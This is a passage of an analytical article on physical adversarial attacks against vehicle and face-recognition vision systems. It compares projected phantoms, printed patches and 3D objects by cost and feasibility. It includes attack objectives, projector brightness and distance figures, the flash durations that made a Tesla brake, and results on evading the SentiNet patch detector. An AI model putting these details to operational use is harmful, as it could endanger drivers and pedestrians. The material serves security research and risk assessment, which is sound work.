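# What physical attacks on vision systems cost the attacker: projected images, printed patches and 3D objects compared

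## What are these attacks, and what does an attacker have to pay?

A physical attack on a vision system changes what the camera looks at without altering the software behind it, so the attacker needs no password or cable into the machine. Much of the research concerns self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn, read signs, brake or steer while a person drives. Researchers have fooled such systems, or neural networks like the ones inside them, with projectors, digital billboards, stickers, printed clothing and 3D-printed shapes. Some of these attacks need little more than an ordinary picture and somewhere to show it, while others need a copy of the target's neural network and people who can write code to optimise the attack against it.

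Three attackers could target a junction with one stop sign in different ways. The first projects a picture of a stop sign onto a wall further up the road, where no sign belongs, so that cars brake unnecessarily. The second puts printed stickers on the real sign, with a pattern computed in advance to prevent the network in a passing car from detecting it. The third replaces the sign with a solid replica, using a computer to choose surface colours or relief that make the network misread it from almost any angle. A human driver would recognise a stop sign, or a picture of one, in every case.

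The projected sign is a phantom, a flat picture that a vision system mistakes for the real object. Phantoms can be projected, shown on a screen or printed. The stickers form an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a neural network misread the scene it appears in. The replica is an adversarial object, a solid object whose computed shape or surface causes errors from many viewpoints.

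### From the camera to the brakes

An attack has to survive every processing step between the sign and the brakes. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad et al., 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, divides this path into four layers. Light passes from the physical world into the sensor layer, where a lens focuses it through a colour filter onto an array of light-sensitive elements. In the data preparation layer, an image signal processor reconstructs full colour from the filtered readings and may also correct the tones, remove noise, and shrink, crop or compress the picture. Neural networks then process the result in the application layer. For each object it finds, an object detector returns a box around it, a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score.

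Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe what happens after detection in a self-driving car in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title (it stands for "systematization of knowledge"). Tracking software links detections over time, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and a planning module decides whether to cruise, stop or change lane. A detection error may not affect how the car drives, because the missed object may still be too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the tracker may bridge a gap of a few frames.

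An attack can succeed at the model level, where the network errs on single images, or at the system level, where the whole product displays or does something different. Only about a quarter of the works that Shen and colleagues surveyed tested for system-level success, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most heavily studied component. When they ran well-known stop-sign attacks through 45 simulated combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. Their survey covers papers up to about 2021, so the shares may have changed since, but much of the evidence on these attacks dates from that period.

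### Medium and content

In most of these attacks, the attacker chooses a medium and its content. The medium is light, print or a solid object. The content is either plain, meaning an ordinary picture or object, or a pattern computed to fool a model.

| Medium | Plain content | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A stop sign flashed inside a billboard advertisement | A computed texture that a projector casts onto a real object |
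| Print | A poster of a speed-limit sign at the roadside | Computed stickers on a stop sign |
| Solid | An ordinary board that a drone holds in the air | A traffic cone with a computed change of shape |

The billboard and drone examples are both real. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla on autopilot stop in the middle of the road with a stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement. Shen and colleagues list the drone example as an attack on LiDAR (laser ranging), in which a board held at a particular point in the air made the detector miss the vehicle in front. This example shows that the columns can overlap, because the board itself wasn't designed by a computer, but the attackers relied on the model's confidence scores and so, in a sense, computed its position.

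The medium usually determines how much the equipment costs, and the content usually determines how much the attacker must know about the model. The ratings that Kühr and colleagues gave to published attacks mostly support this. A well-known 2018 sticker attack needed only readily available equipment but complete knowledge of the model, while the phantom attack needed more specialised equipment but no knowledge of the model. One exception is a projected computed pattern that they also classed as needing no inside knowledge, because an attacker can sometimes find a pattern without seeing the model's internals.

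### How a computer finds the pattern

An image classifier assigns a probability $P(y \mid x)$ to each class $y$ for an image $x$. Suppose the attacker wants the class $y^*$, say "speed limit", for a picture of a stop sign. In the simplest version the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y^* \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon .$$

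The constraint keeps the altered image close to the original. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the difference between them, for instance as the largest change to any one pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the attacker allows. An attacker who designs a patch usually limits the area instead, allowing any colours inside the patch but no changes outside it. An attacker who does not care which wrong answer the model gives can lower the probability of the right class without using $y^*$.

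The attacker uses gradients to compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the target probability, then shifts all the pixels slightly to raise it and repeats. The process resembles training, except that the image changes while the network's weights stay fixed.

A pattern found this way is brittle because it fits one exact grid of pixel values. A real camera never reproduces that grid, since the car approaches, the light changes and the lens adds noise. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that minor transformations could break adversarial images, and that difficulties like this led some researchers to conclude physical attacks were no threat. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2017 paper told makers of autonomous vehicles not to worry, but two papers in 2018 then demonstrated physical attacks on camera object detection.

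The technique that did most to overcome the brittleness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations that imitate the world: rotations, changes of distance, brighter or darker light, camera noise. The objective becomes

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] .$$

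$t$ is one random transformation, $t(x')$ is the pattern as the camera would see it under that transformation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many draws. The first term is the old objective (the loss, with its sign flipped), averaged over conditions. The second term penalises visible difference, where $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step the computer draws a few new transformations, applies them, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. A change that helps from one angle but hurts from the others cancels out in the average, so the changes that remain work from most angles.

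Athalye and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class and 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. It gave the correct label for 0.9% of the altered views, compared with 70.0% for the unaltered images. The transformations were simulated, but the team also made physical examples, including a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier mostly labeled a rifle. These tests used an ordinary image classifier whose internals the team could read, so the conditions were very different from attacking an unknown detector in a moving car.

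Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of conditions a pattern must survive, the larger the change to the image generally has to be, so a pattern meant to work at every distance and in any light will tend to be more conspicuous. $T$ is also only the attacker's guess at those conditions. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) lists what it should cover for a flat printed pattern, including different cameras, partial obstruction and bending of the patch. Because printing adds further errors, researchers commonly add two penalty terms, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*. One penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the other penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

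### What the attacker knows, and wants

How an attacker can get the gradient depends on what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute the gradient directly. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the model's confidence scores or the sensor's detailed parameters, but perhaps not the weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% assumed white-box knowledge, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box. Carmakers don't usually publish their networks, so outsiders are least likely to have the white-box knowledge that most of these attacks assume.

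The usual way round the problem is a surrogate model, one that the attacker does have and uses in place of the unknown target. It can be a public network that does the same job. It can also be an imitation that the attacker builds by feeding images to the target and recording its answers, as Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, describe. The attacker computes a pattern on the surrogate and hopes for transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the target. (Terms vary here. Guesmi and colleagues file transfer attacks under "grey-box", whereas Shen and colleagues count them as black-box, which is the more natural reading when the attacker has seen nothing of the target's internals.)

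An attacker who uses a plain picture avoids all this. A phantom stop sign works because the detector is good at finding stop signs, so any system that detects signs from camera images alone is a potential target.

Attacks fall into hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a real object or sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect one that is not there. Hiding a stop sign can send a car through a junction, and hiding a vehicle can cause a collision. A false obstacle or red light can leave a car stuck and block the traffic behind it, and a false stop sign on a fast road could cause a rear-end crash. A plain picture cannot easily hide a sign, because without a computed pattern the attacker more or less has to cover the sign up, and human drivers would notice. Hiding attacks probably also have to last longer. One clear view in time may be enough for the car to stop, so a hiding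 attack has to keep working over most of the car's approach, whereas the billboard phantom, an appearing attack, needed an eighth of a second.

### Five costs in the standard, and three outside it

The car industry already has a list of what an attack demands. It is in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles that ISO/SAE (2021) issued. The standard does not prescribe one way to rate how feasible an attack is, and an annex gives three examples. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that two of the three give the lowest rating to every attack that needs physical access, whatever the details, which makes them useless for telling one such attack from another. The third example adds up points for five factors:

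- Elapsed time, to find the weakness and then develop and apply the attack. For a phantom this may mean little more than choosing a picture and a place. For an adversarial object it includes modelling, optimisation and fabrication.
- Specialist expertise, from layman to a team of several experts.
- Knowledge of the target, from public information to strictly confidential. A white-box attack on a commercial car sits near the confidential end, unless the network has leaked or someone has extracted it.
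- Window of opportunity, which covers access: whether the attacker can reach the right place, and for how long.
- Equipment, from standard through specialised to bespoke.

The factors have to be adapted to fit camera attacks. Kühr and colleagues dropped elapsed time because most of the attacks they rated exploit hardware characteristics, which they said would distort its meaning. They equated white-, gray- and black-box with levels of knowledge, and they replaced window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack. The last change is the weakest of the three because distance does not capture the access an attacker needs beforehand. A sticker may deceive a car from ten metres away, but someone first had to stand at the sign and put it there. Breier and Hou also cite a critique from within the industry reporting that analysts understand window of opportunity in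 very different ways.

The risk of arrest and the evidence left behind also matter to an attacker, but neither has a factor of its own. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces the abstract of an early version of the phantom research, which describes exposure of the attacker's identity as a cost that had so far held back attacks on driver assistance. A projected image disappears when the projector is turned off, though passing cars may have recorded it. A sticker stays on the sign, where the police can collect it, and a solid object may also be traceable to its maker.

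The remaining omission is the number of victims per deployment. A patch on a sign reaches every car that passes until someone removes it, while a projector that an attacker aims at one car and then packs away reaches only that car. However, a computed pattern threatens only the cars whose networks it can fool.

### Cost per successful attack

A simple formula puts the money and the victims together:

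$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{P + n\,c}{n\,v\,s}$$

The attacker pays the preparation cost $P$ once. Each of the $n$ deployments then costs $c$, which includes travel, materials and, if one can put a figure on it, the risk of being caught. During each deployment $v$ targets pass, and the attack affects a share $s$ of them. As $n$ grows, the preparation cost is spread over more deployments, and the cost per affected target approaches $c/(vs)$.

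The split between $P$ and $c$ follows a distinction that is used in smart card certification but missing from the car standard. Breier and Hou note that smart card evaluators rate the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another device once the method is known. Computed patterns also require an expensive search first, after which copies are cheap.

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real attack.

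| Invented figures | Cheap attack | Dear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, $P$ | $100 | $4,000 |
| Cost of each deployment, $c$ | $20 | $100 |
| Deployments, $n$ | 10 | 10 |
| Targets passing each, $v$ | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate, $s$ | 0.5% | 50% |
| Total spent | $300 | $5,000 |
| Expected successes | 1 | 100 |
| Cost per success | $300 | $50 |

The more expensive attack costs almost 17 times as much in total as the cheaper one, but a sixth as much per success. An attacker who reuses a published pattern that works may pay almost nothing for preparation, which lowers the cost of the more expensive attack to $10 per success.

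A serious objection to any formula like this is that no single value can represent an attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier (2024) reached that conclusion in *RMF*, a framework for measuring risk in machine-learning models, and they report four values that an analyst has to interpret separately. The objection has merit, because an attacker with $1,000 cannot mount the more expensive attack at all, however good its average, and no sum of money reliably buys a confidential model. An average over 200 is also of little use to somebody who wants to stop one particular car once. The formula is for comparing attacks that an adversary could already carry out.

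Even then, the answer depends on the success rate $s$. If the cheap attack succeeded 5% of the time instead of 0.5%, its cost per success would drop to $30 and the ranking would reverse. In the formula, $s$ should be the system-level rate, the share of passing cars that actually brake or fail to brake, but most published experiments measured how often a network misread an image.

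## What does it take to project a false object?

Researchers have tried projected phantoms on products that drivers could buy, so the evidence is closer to the system level than it is for most attacks. But the vehicle results come from only two products, both on sale by 2020, and several are single demonstrations with no count of failed attempts.

### Why a plain picture works

An object detector learns from photographs in which people have drawn a box around each sign, car or pedestrian and named it. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and names match the human ones, and the network learns which outlines, edges and colours go with which name. If the training photographs include no projections labelled "fake", training never penalises the network for reporting a projection as an object. The network therefore isn't trained to use the clues a person would use, such as bricks showing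 through the picture or a stop sign appearing on a tree. Even without an attacker, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, makes the same error when it marks photographs of people in advertisements as pedestrians.

Nassi and colleagues say that phantoms aren't bugs, because no programmer can remove them by adding an "if" to the code. Their projected road signs fooled seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the detector, and the images did not have to be computed for any particular one. Those rates may be somewhat inflated, since the team collected its phantom images by running one strong detector over dashcam footage and keeping the signs it found.

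Another advantage of signs over pedestrians as phantoms is that real signs are flat, like projections. As a car moves, the nearer parts of a solid object shift in the image more than the farther parts, while all parts of a projected figure shift together. This difference can expose a false pedestrian, but it is much less help against a false stop sign.

### Reading signs on a Mobileye device

The first target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit that owners add to an existing car. Its camera faces the road from the windscreen and a small display shows warnings and speed limits, but the unit cannot brake or steer. In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device past them at about 25 km/h, changing one property of the sign at a time.

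| Property | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Five diameters | No detection below 16 cm; larger signs worked from roughly 5 to 16 metres |
| Colour | False colours, including black and white | The device accepted all of them |
| Outline | Seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star | The device rejected all of them |
| Display time | Shorter and shorter flashes | 100 milliseconds was enough; shorter flashes failed |
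| Daylight | 20 drives for every hour of the day | Some success at all hours, most in the evening and at night |
| Number | 21 speed limits not in real use | The device ignored 15, read one as shown and replaced five with another limit, such as 80 for 88 |

The colour result makes the attack cheaper, because a weak projector washes out colours and this device worked without them. The outline result probably makes the attack a little harder, since a circle projected onto a wall at an angle becomes an oval. The team suspected that the camera's frame rate explained the 100-millisecond limit.

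The paper concludes from the last row that the device does not ignore false speed limits, which is hard to reconcile with 15 blanks out of 21. The device seems to have had a list of limits it would display, and to have read some false limits as similar ones on that list. This does not hinder an attacker, because a picture of an ordinary sign is easier to find than a picture of an invented one.

After the tests with the screen, the team tried something closer to a real attack. They mounted the projector on a drone, a DJI Matrice 600, and drove the Renault through a town. The drone projected the sign onto a building near the passing car, according to the 2021 workshop version of the work by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues. The display showed 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30. *MobilBye* reports this as a success but doesn't say how many drives it took. The immediate effect was a wrong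 number on a small screen, and any harm would have depended on a driver believing that number on a city street.

### Braking a Tesla

A phantom is more dangerous to a Tesla on Autopilot because the car acts on what it detects. The same group, with other colleagues, closed a road with official permission and projected a human figure onto it in front of a Tesla Model X with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a pedestrian and the car braked, even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid object to detect. The car slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h) in the team's published measurement, although some press accounts describe it as stopping.

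The researchers next tested how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They placed a screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected 24 videos onto it at 24 frames a second. A stop sign appeared for one frame at a time in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to a full second. They varied when the sign appeared within each second so that the result would not depend on lucky timing. The car detected every appearance that lasted about 416 milliseconds or longer.

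The videos got shorter as the phantoms got longer, so "every appearance" can refer to a small number. The video with ten-frame phantoms (416 milliseconds) lasted 15 seconds and contained only 15 of them. If the team played it once, 15 detections out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate of a little over 80%. The perfect scores at all the longer durations make a rate that low unlikely, but they were also measured with the car facing a clean white screen two metres away.

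In the billboard test described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) used a Model X with HW3, the newest version of Tesla's Autopilot hardware at the time. They took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and added a stop sign to the upper left corner for nine consecutive frames. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. The car approached on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped in the road.

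The sign that stopped the Tesla was probably visible for half a second, though accounts differ. The published papers give 500 milliseconds for the Tesla demonstration, while the team's project page gives 125 milliseconds, a figure that has been widely repeated. The shorter time almost certainly belongs to the Mobileye device. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a 2020 Wired article, gives 0.42 seconds for reliably deceiving the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye, and Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* divides the figures in the same way.

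Half a second is still short enough that a driver may miss the image. A car at 60 km/h covers about eight metres in that time, and the driver has little reason to study the corner of an advertisement. The researchers also wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of a video frame least likely to attract a viewer's eye. When they reported their findings, Tesla replied that Autopilot is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. An attentive driver could cancel the braking only after it had begun, and by then the car behind may already be too close.

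### Six claims about cost

Nassi and colleagues claim that an attacker using phantoms can work remotely, needs no special expertise, white-box access or complex preparation, leaves no evidence at the scene, and can use equipment worth a few hundred dollars. Each of these six claims is true of at least one way of showing the phantom, but no single way satisfies all six.

| Claim | Projector on the ground | Projector on a drone | Hacked billboard |
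|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | No | Yes | Yes |
| No special expertise | Largely true | Needs a competent pilot | Needs someone who can break in |
| No white-box access | True | True | True |
| No evidence at the scene | True after the attacker leaves | True if the drone gets away | True, though records may exist elsewhere |
| No complex preparation | Needs a site and good timing | Needs a site, timing and a flight | Needs an intrusion and an edited video |
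| A few hundred dollars | Plausible | False for the drone in the tests | Plausible for equipment; the skill costs more |

The claim that the attacker doesn't need access to the model is the best supported. The researchers never looked inside either product, and they used ordinary pictures. Kaspersky points out that the attacker only needs to know how long to show the image, but the team needed the car to learn that. Anyone can now copy their timings for these particular systems, but an attacker who wants a barely visible phantom for a newer car would have to test it on one, and a car costs far more than a projector. The attacker can avoid that expense by leaving the picture up for several seconds, but people may notice it.

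#### Surface, darkness and a line of sight

A projector on the ground is the cheapest option and the one that depends most on location. Sunlight washes out the image, and headlights can wash out the details of a phantom directly ahead of the car. Brick, leaves and rough walls distort the image, but not always enough to stop the attack, since the team fooled both products at night with signs projected onto trees. The Mobileye tests had some success in daylight, but they used a white screen a few metres from the projector, and few streets have one.

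The attacker has to find a fairly smooth surface that approaching cameras will see in time, with a place nearby for the projector, and then wait there after dark. This takes scouting but not much skill, and it puts a person with a bright projector close to where cars start braking for no visible reason. The attack works best on quiet, dark roads, where there are often fewer cars to target.

#### Flying the projector

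Using a drone means nobody has to stand at the roadside, but it adds to the cost. DJI (2016) launched the Matrice 600 at $4,599, including flight controller and batteries but no projector. That is roughly ten times "a few hundred dollars". An attacker may be able to spend less, because the Matrice 600 can lift six kilograms and a portable projector presumably weighs much less. The team may have used this model only because it already had one. DJI no longer makes it, according to UAV Systems International's *DJI Matrice 600*, a dealer's page that still shows the launch price, and second-hand prices are unknown.

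Flight time is also short. DJI lists 36 minutes with a light camera and 16 with a heavy one, so an attacker targeting a particular car has to know when it will pass. The researchers had permission to close the road for their Tesla pedestrian test, but they didn't fly the projector because local rules banned drones near roads and highways. An attacker could ignore such rules, but someone might report a large six-rotor drone hovering over traffic. No one has tested whether a picture projected from a hovering drone is steady enough to make a Tesla brake. The only published success with a flying projector made the Mobileye display show the wrong speed limit.

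#### Getting into a billboard

The billboard version looks the cheapest in equipment, since it needs no projector or aircraft, and nobody has to be at the roadside. But the attacker needs the skill to hack a billboard, a step the researchers quite properly left out by using their own television. They point to earlier hacks of digital billboards, which are reasonable evidence that some billboards are vulnerable but don't show how long an intruder would need to get into one at a useful location. Someone who can do it is hardly a layman under the ISO/SAE rating. The legal route, buying a slot for an altered advertisement, would require no hacking but would leave the advertising company with a customer's name and a payment.

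In the test, the television also stood in the middle of the road, straight ahead of the car, whereas a commercial billboard stands off to one side, usually higher and farther away. A car's software may treat a stop sign there differently. The researchers told Wired that their method would easily adapt to a highway billboard, but they did not test this. They may be right, since a billboard's larger screen could show a larger sign.

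If it did work, the billboard would give the attacker the best return of the three. Nearly all the effort and expense goes into preparation, and after the break-in the advertisement repeats all day in front of every passing car. A projector on a tripod needs almost no preparation, but the attacker risks arrest every night it is used.

The claim about evidence is accurate only because it is limited to evidence "at the scene". A compromised billboard may keep the altered video file or a record of the login, and a crashed drone provides much more information than a sticker.

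All three versions lack a system-level success rate on a real road. The Mobileye team counted drives by hour of the day, but used a prepared screen. The Tesla evidence consists of detection counts at two metres and two filmed successes. Without a real-road success rate, we can't tell from the low equipment price how much a successful attack would cost.

### Do phantoms still work on current cars?

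The experiments used a Mobileye add-on from the last decade and a Tesla with hardware the company has since replaced. Nobody appears to have published a retest of projected phantoms on current cars. This could be because the attack stopped working, or because few people have a spare car and a closed road for testing.

The nearest substitute is an amateur test with a printed image. In March 2025 a YouTuber, Kyle Paul, built a wall printed with a picture of the road continuing behind it and drove two Teslas towards it. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that a 2022 Model Y using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software, failed to detect the wall, and that Paul had to brake by hand on every run. The car news site InsideEVs identifies the Model Y's computer as Hardware 3, the same generation as in the billboard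 test, though the Model Y ran much newer software. The Cybertruck, which had Hardware 4 and a later version of the software, did better.

The wall hides a real obstacle, whereas a phantom makes the car detect one that isn't there, but both depend on the car mistaking a flat picture for a real scene. The Model Y result suggests that five years of software updates had not fixed that weakness on the older hardware. The Cybertruck result is mildly encouraging, but one vehicle and one wall cannot establish much about projected pedestrians. The two cars also differed in both computer and software, so the test cannot show which made the difference.

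### Projected lanes on a small robot

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran a phantom attack and several digital attacks on the same small wheeled robot. The robot follows a track using one camera and a network that predicts the point to steer towards. For the phantom attack, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. The team made ten 13-second runs for each attack, with five seconds of each run free of interference and eight under attack.

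Two of the digital attacks used gradients to compute a pattern. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, in this case ten. (The "projected" in its name refers to a mathematical operation, not to light.) Both used white-box access and altered the frames in the robot's software after the camera had taken them.

| Condition | Average steering deviation |
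|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 |
| FGSM | 0.272 |
| PGD | 0.419 |

The projected lines pushed the steering off course about as far as FGSM did, and the attacker needed no access to the model or the software. Taken at face value, the paper's limit on the digital attacks was generous, letting them change each pixel by nearly a quarter of the full brightness range. PGD caused more steering error, but it also made the robot take about 35 times as long to process each frame, and some of the extra error may come from that delay.

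Nguyen and colleagues warn that attacks with different targets are not directly comparable, and there are other reasons for caution. A robot that only follows lines is close to an ideal target for false lines. It moved at one to two metres per second under controlled lighting and had no second sensor to check the camera against. The team measured how far the steering deviated, but not whether the robot left its lane. The computed patterns were tested only in software, so the experiment can't show how they compare with a plain projection in the physical world. It does suggest that an attacker can sometimes cause a similar amount of disruption with a plain picture as with complete knowledge of the network.

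### A ghost in front of a face scanner

Face recognition is a harder test for plain pictures because the attacker usually wants one particular wrong answer. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to float among the actors. In their version, glass between the camera and a face reflects a second face from a tablet, and the camera records a blend of the two. The attacker uses a common mobile device and ordinary glass, and doesn't need access to the recognition model or a computed pattern.

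The tests covered 100 identities and five open-source face matchers. The headline figure is that one matcher, ArcFace, accepted 32.75% of the attacked frames as somebody else. ArcFace matched the face the attacker had chosen in only 6.73% of frames. In 25.34%, it matched a third person, who was neither in front of the camera nor in the reflection. Across the five matchers, the chosen face matched in between 0.47% and 9.30% of frames. These figures come from a lenient setting, at which a matcher wrongly accepts about one in twenty comparisons between different people even without an attack. At a stricter setting of one in a hundred, ArcFace never matched the chosen face.

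The paper also reports that the ghosts got past software meant to reject photographs, masks and screens. With the ghosts at full strength, three such detectors passed about 80% to 95% of the attacked frames as live faces. But the "genuine" faces in the test were photographs on a laptop screen, not live people, and the detectors passed 90% to 95% of those without a ghost. Detectors that accept a laptop screen as a live person are a weak test of the attack, and for two of the three, the ghost lowered the pass rate. The authors argue that human subjects would not change their conclusions, but the high pass rate without ghosts gives reason to doubt this for the detector results.

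The rates per frame may still understate the risk to a system that checks many frames and opens on the first match. With the stricter setting, a matcher called buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos, and all the frames it wrongly accepted matched the chosen face. An attacker who can stand at an unattended kiosk for 15 seconds might think that worth trying, but staff at a desk would probably ask about the sheet of glass.

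## What does it take to project a computed pattern?

An attacker with a projector needs a computed pattern to make a vision system miss a real stop sign. Unlike a plain phantom, this pattern requires a model to optimise against, either the target's own network or a surrogate. It also requires measuring how the projector, the surface and the camera alter colours, because the pattern only works if the camera records roughly the computed colours.

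Colour is a problem because a projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a white letter as a black sticker can. On the red part of a stop sign, most projected colours come out as some shade of red. If the attacker ignores this, the computed pattern will include colours that the projector cannot produce on the sign.

### Hiding a stop sign

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) showed how to meet both requirements. The name stands for short-lived adversarial perturbations. The attacker aims a projector at a real sign and turns the pattern on when a particular car approaches. This requires a line of sight to the sign but no contact with it.

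The team first projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, one at a time, and recorded the results with a webcam. They used the recording to train a small neural network to predict what colour the camera would record for any combination of sign colour and projected colour. Recording and training each took less than two minutes.

Next they searched for the pattern. They joined the colour model to the target network, so that gradients could pass from the network's output all the way back to the projected image. In slightly simplified form, they solved

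$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\big[\,J\big(f(t + m \cdot P(x, w))\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert P(x,w) - x\rVert \;+\; \mathrm{TV}(w) .$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the sign, $w$ is the projected image, and $P(x,w)$ is the colour model's prediction of how the lit sign will look. Each $m$ gives that sign a random size and angle, and each $t$ is a random road background. The target network $f$ processes the combined image, and $J$ measures its confidence that the image contains a stop sign. The average over $t$ and $m$ is again expectation over transformation, now with the projector included. The last two terms keep the change to the sign small and penalise jumps in colour, which a camera would blur. For YOLOv3, a fast detector that researchers often use, the search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

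Finally, the team projected the pattern onto a real 60 cm stop sign from two metres away, using an office projector that cost about $1,500. They filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side. They had used a different camera for the colour measurements, which made the test harder but more realistic.

The researchers ran the videos through four networks. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN search a whole scene for objects, while Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN only classify a cropped image of a sign. The table shows how often each network missed the sign when the projected pattern had been computed for that network. Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface, and an office has about 500 lux.

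| Network | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| Lisa-CNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat higher figures for Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN in the brighter settings, but the trend is the same.)

Mask R-CNN resisted the attack best as the light increased. It sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, and projected light can change a sign's colour but not its shape. However, it took up to 14 times as long as YOLOv3 to process an image, which is a drawback in a car.

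The content of the projection mattered for at least one network, Gtsrb-CNN. In transfer tests at 120 lux, patterns computed for the two detectors never fooled it, although they were also bright projections on the same sign. The main comparison was with an unlit sign, so it doesn't show whether any bright light would have had the same effect.

### The attacker needs dim light and a nearby position

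Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the attack is feasible below about 400 lux, roughly the light of a clear sunrise or sunset. That limit seems high, because Mask R-CNN already detected the sign in 86% of frames at 300 lux. The attack isn't feasible in full daylight. The projector put about 800 lux on the sign when the ambient light was 120 lux. A sunny day is about 18,000 lux, according to the paper, so keeping the same ratio would take 150 times as much projected light.

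Projecting from further away also costs more, because the light spreads out and the projector has to be brighter. The team calculated, but did not test, the maximum distance at which a projector could still deliver 800 lux. It was 7.5 metres for a $3,200 model and 13 metres for a $44,379 model, which costs almost fourteen times as much.

The team also tested the attack with a moving car, on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. They reused patterns from the indoor tests without new measurements. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN missed it in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77% of frames. The car takes roughly three to four seconds to cover those 11 metres, so the pattern had to work for far longer than the half-second phantom that stopped a Tesla. A phone filmed the approach and the networks did not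 control the car, so the test shows only how the models responded.

### A commercial service and a patch detector

The same patterns also fooled Google Vision, a commercial online service that names the objects in a picture, although the team had no access to its internal workings. At 120 lux, patterns computed for YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN hid the stop sign from it in every frame tested. The YOLOv3 patterns hid the sign in 72.3% of frames at 300 lux and 23.7% at 600 lux, compared with 65.9% and 16.7% for the Mask R-CNN patterns.

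That is strong evidence of transfer, but the team used only frames from within six metres, because Google Vision missed most stop signs beyond that even without an attack. A general-purpose service that misses most distant signs is probably easier to fool than a network a carmaker trained to read them.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested whether their patterns could get past SentiNet, a 2020 defence designed to catch adversarial patches. SentiNet finds the region of an image that most influenced the network's answer and pastes it onto other, harmless pictures. If the network misreads those as well, the region is probably a patch. This works against a sticker because its effect comes from a small area. A projection covers the entire sign, leaving no small area to cut out, and the patterns escaped detection in 93% to 100% of the frames tested. The team had to write its own version of SentiNet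 and replace the part that finds the influential region, so the original might perform differently.

The team got much better results from an older defence, retraining the two sign classifiers on images altered with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. At 120 lux, the attack's success rate against Gtsrb-CNN fell from almost 100% to 20%, and against Lisa-CNN it fell to 0.06%. The retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point. But the test used patterns computed before the retraining, and an attacker who knew about the defence could compute new ones.

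### Correcting the projector's distortion in one shot

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used a formula for the colours instead of a trained network. Their method is called OPAD. At each point on the object, the recorded colour is

$$g = V\,M(f) + b .$$

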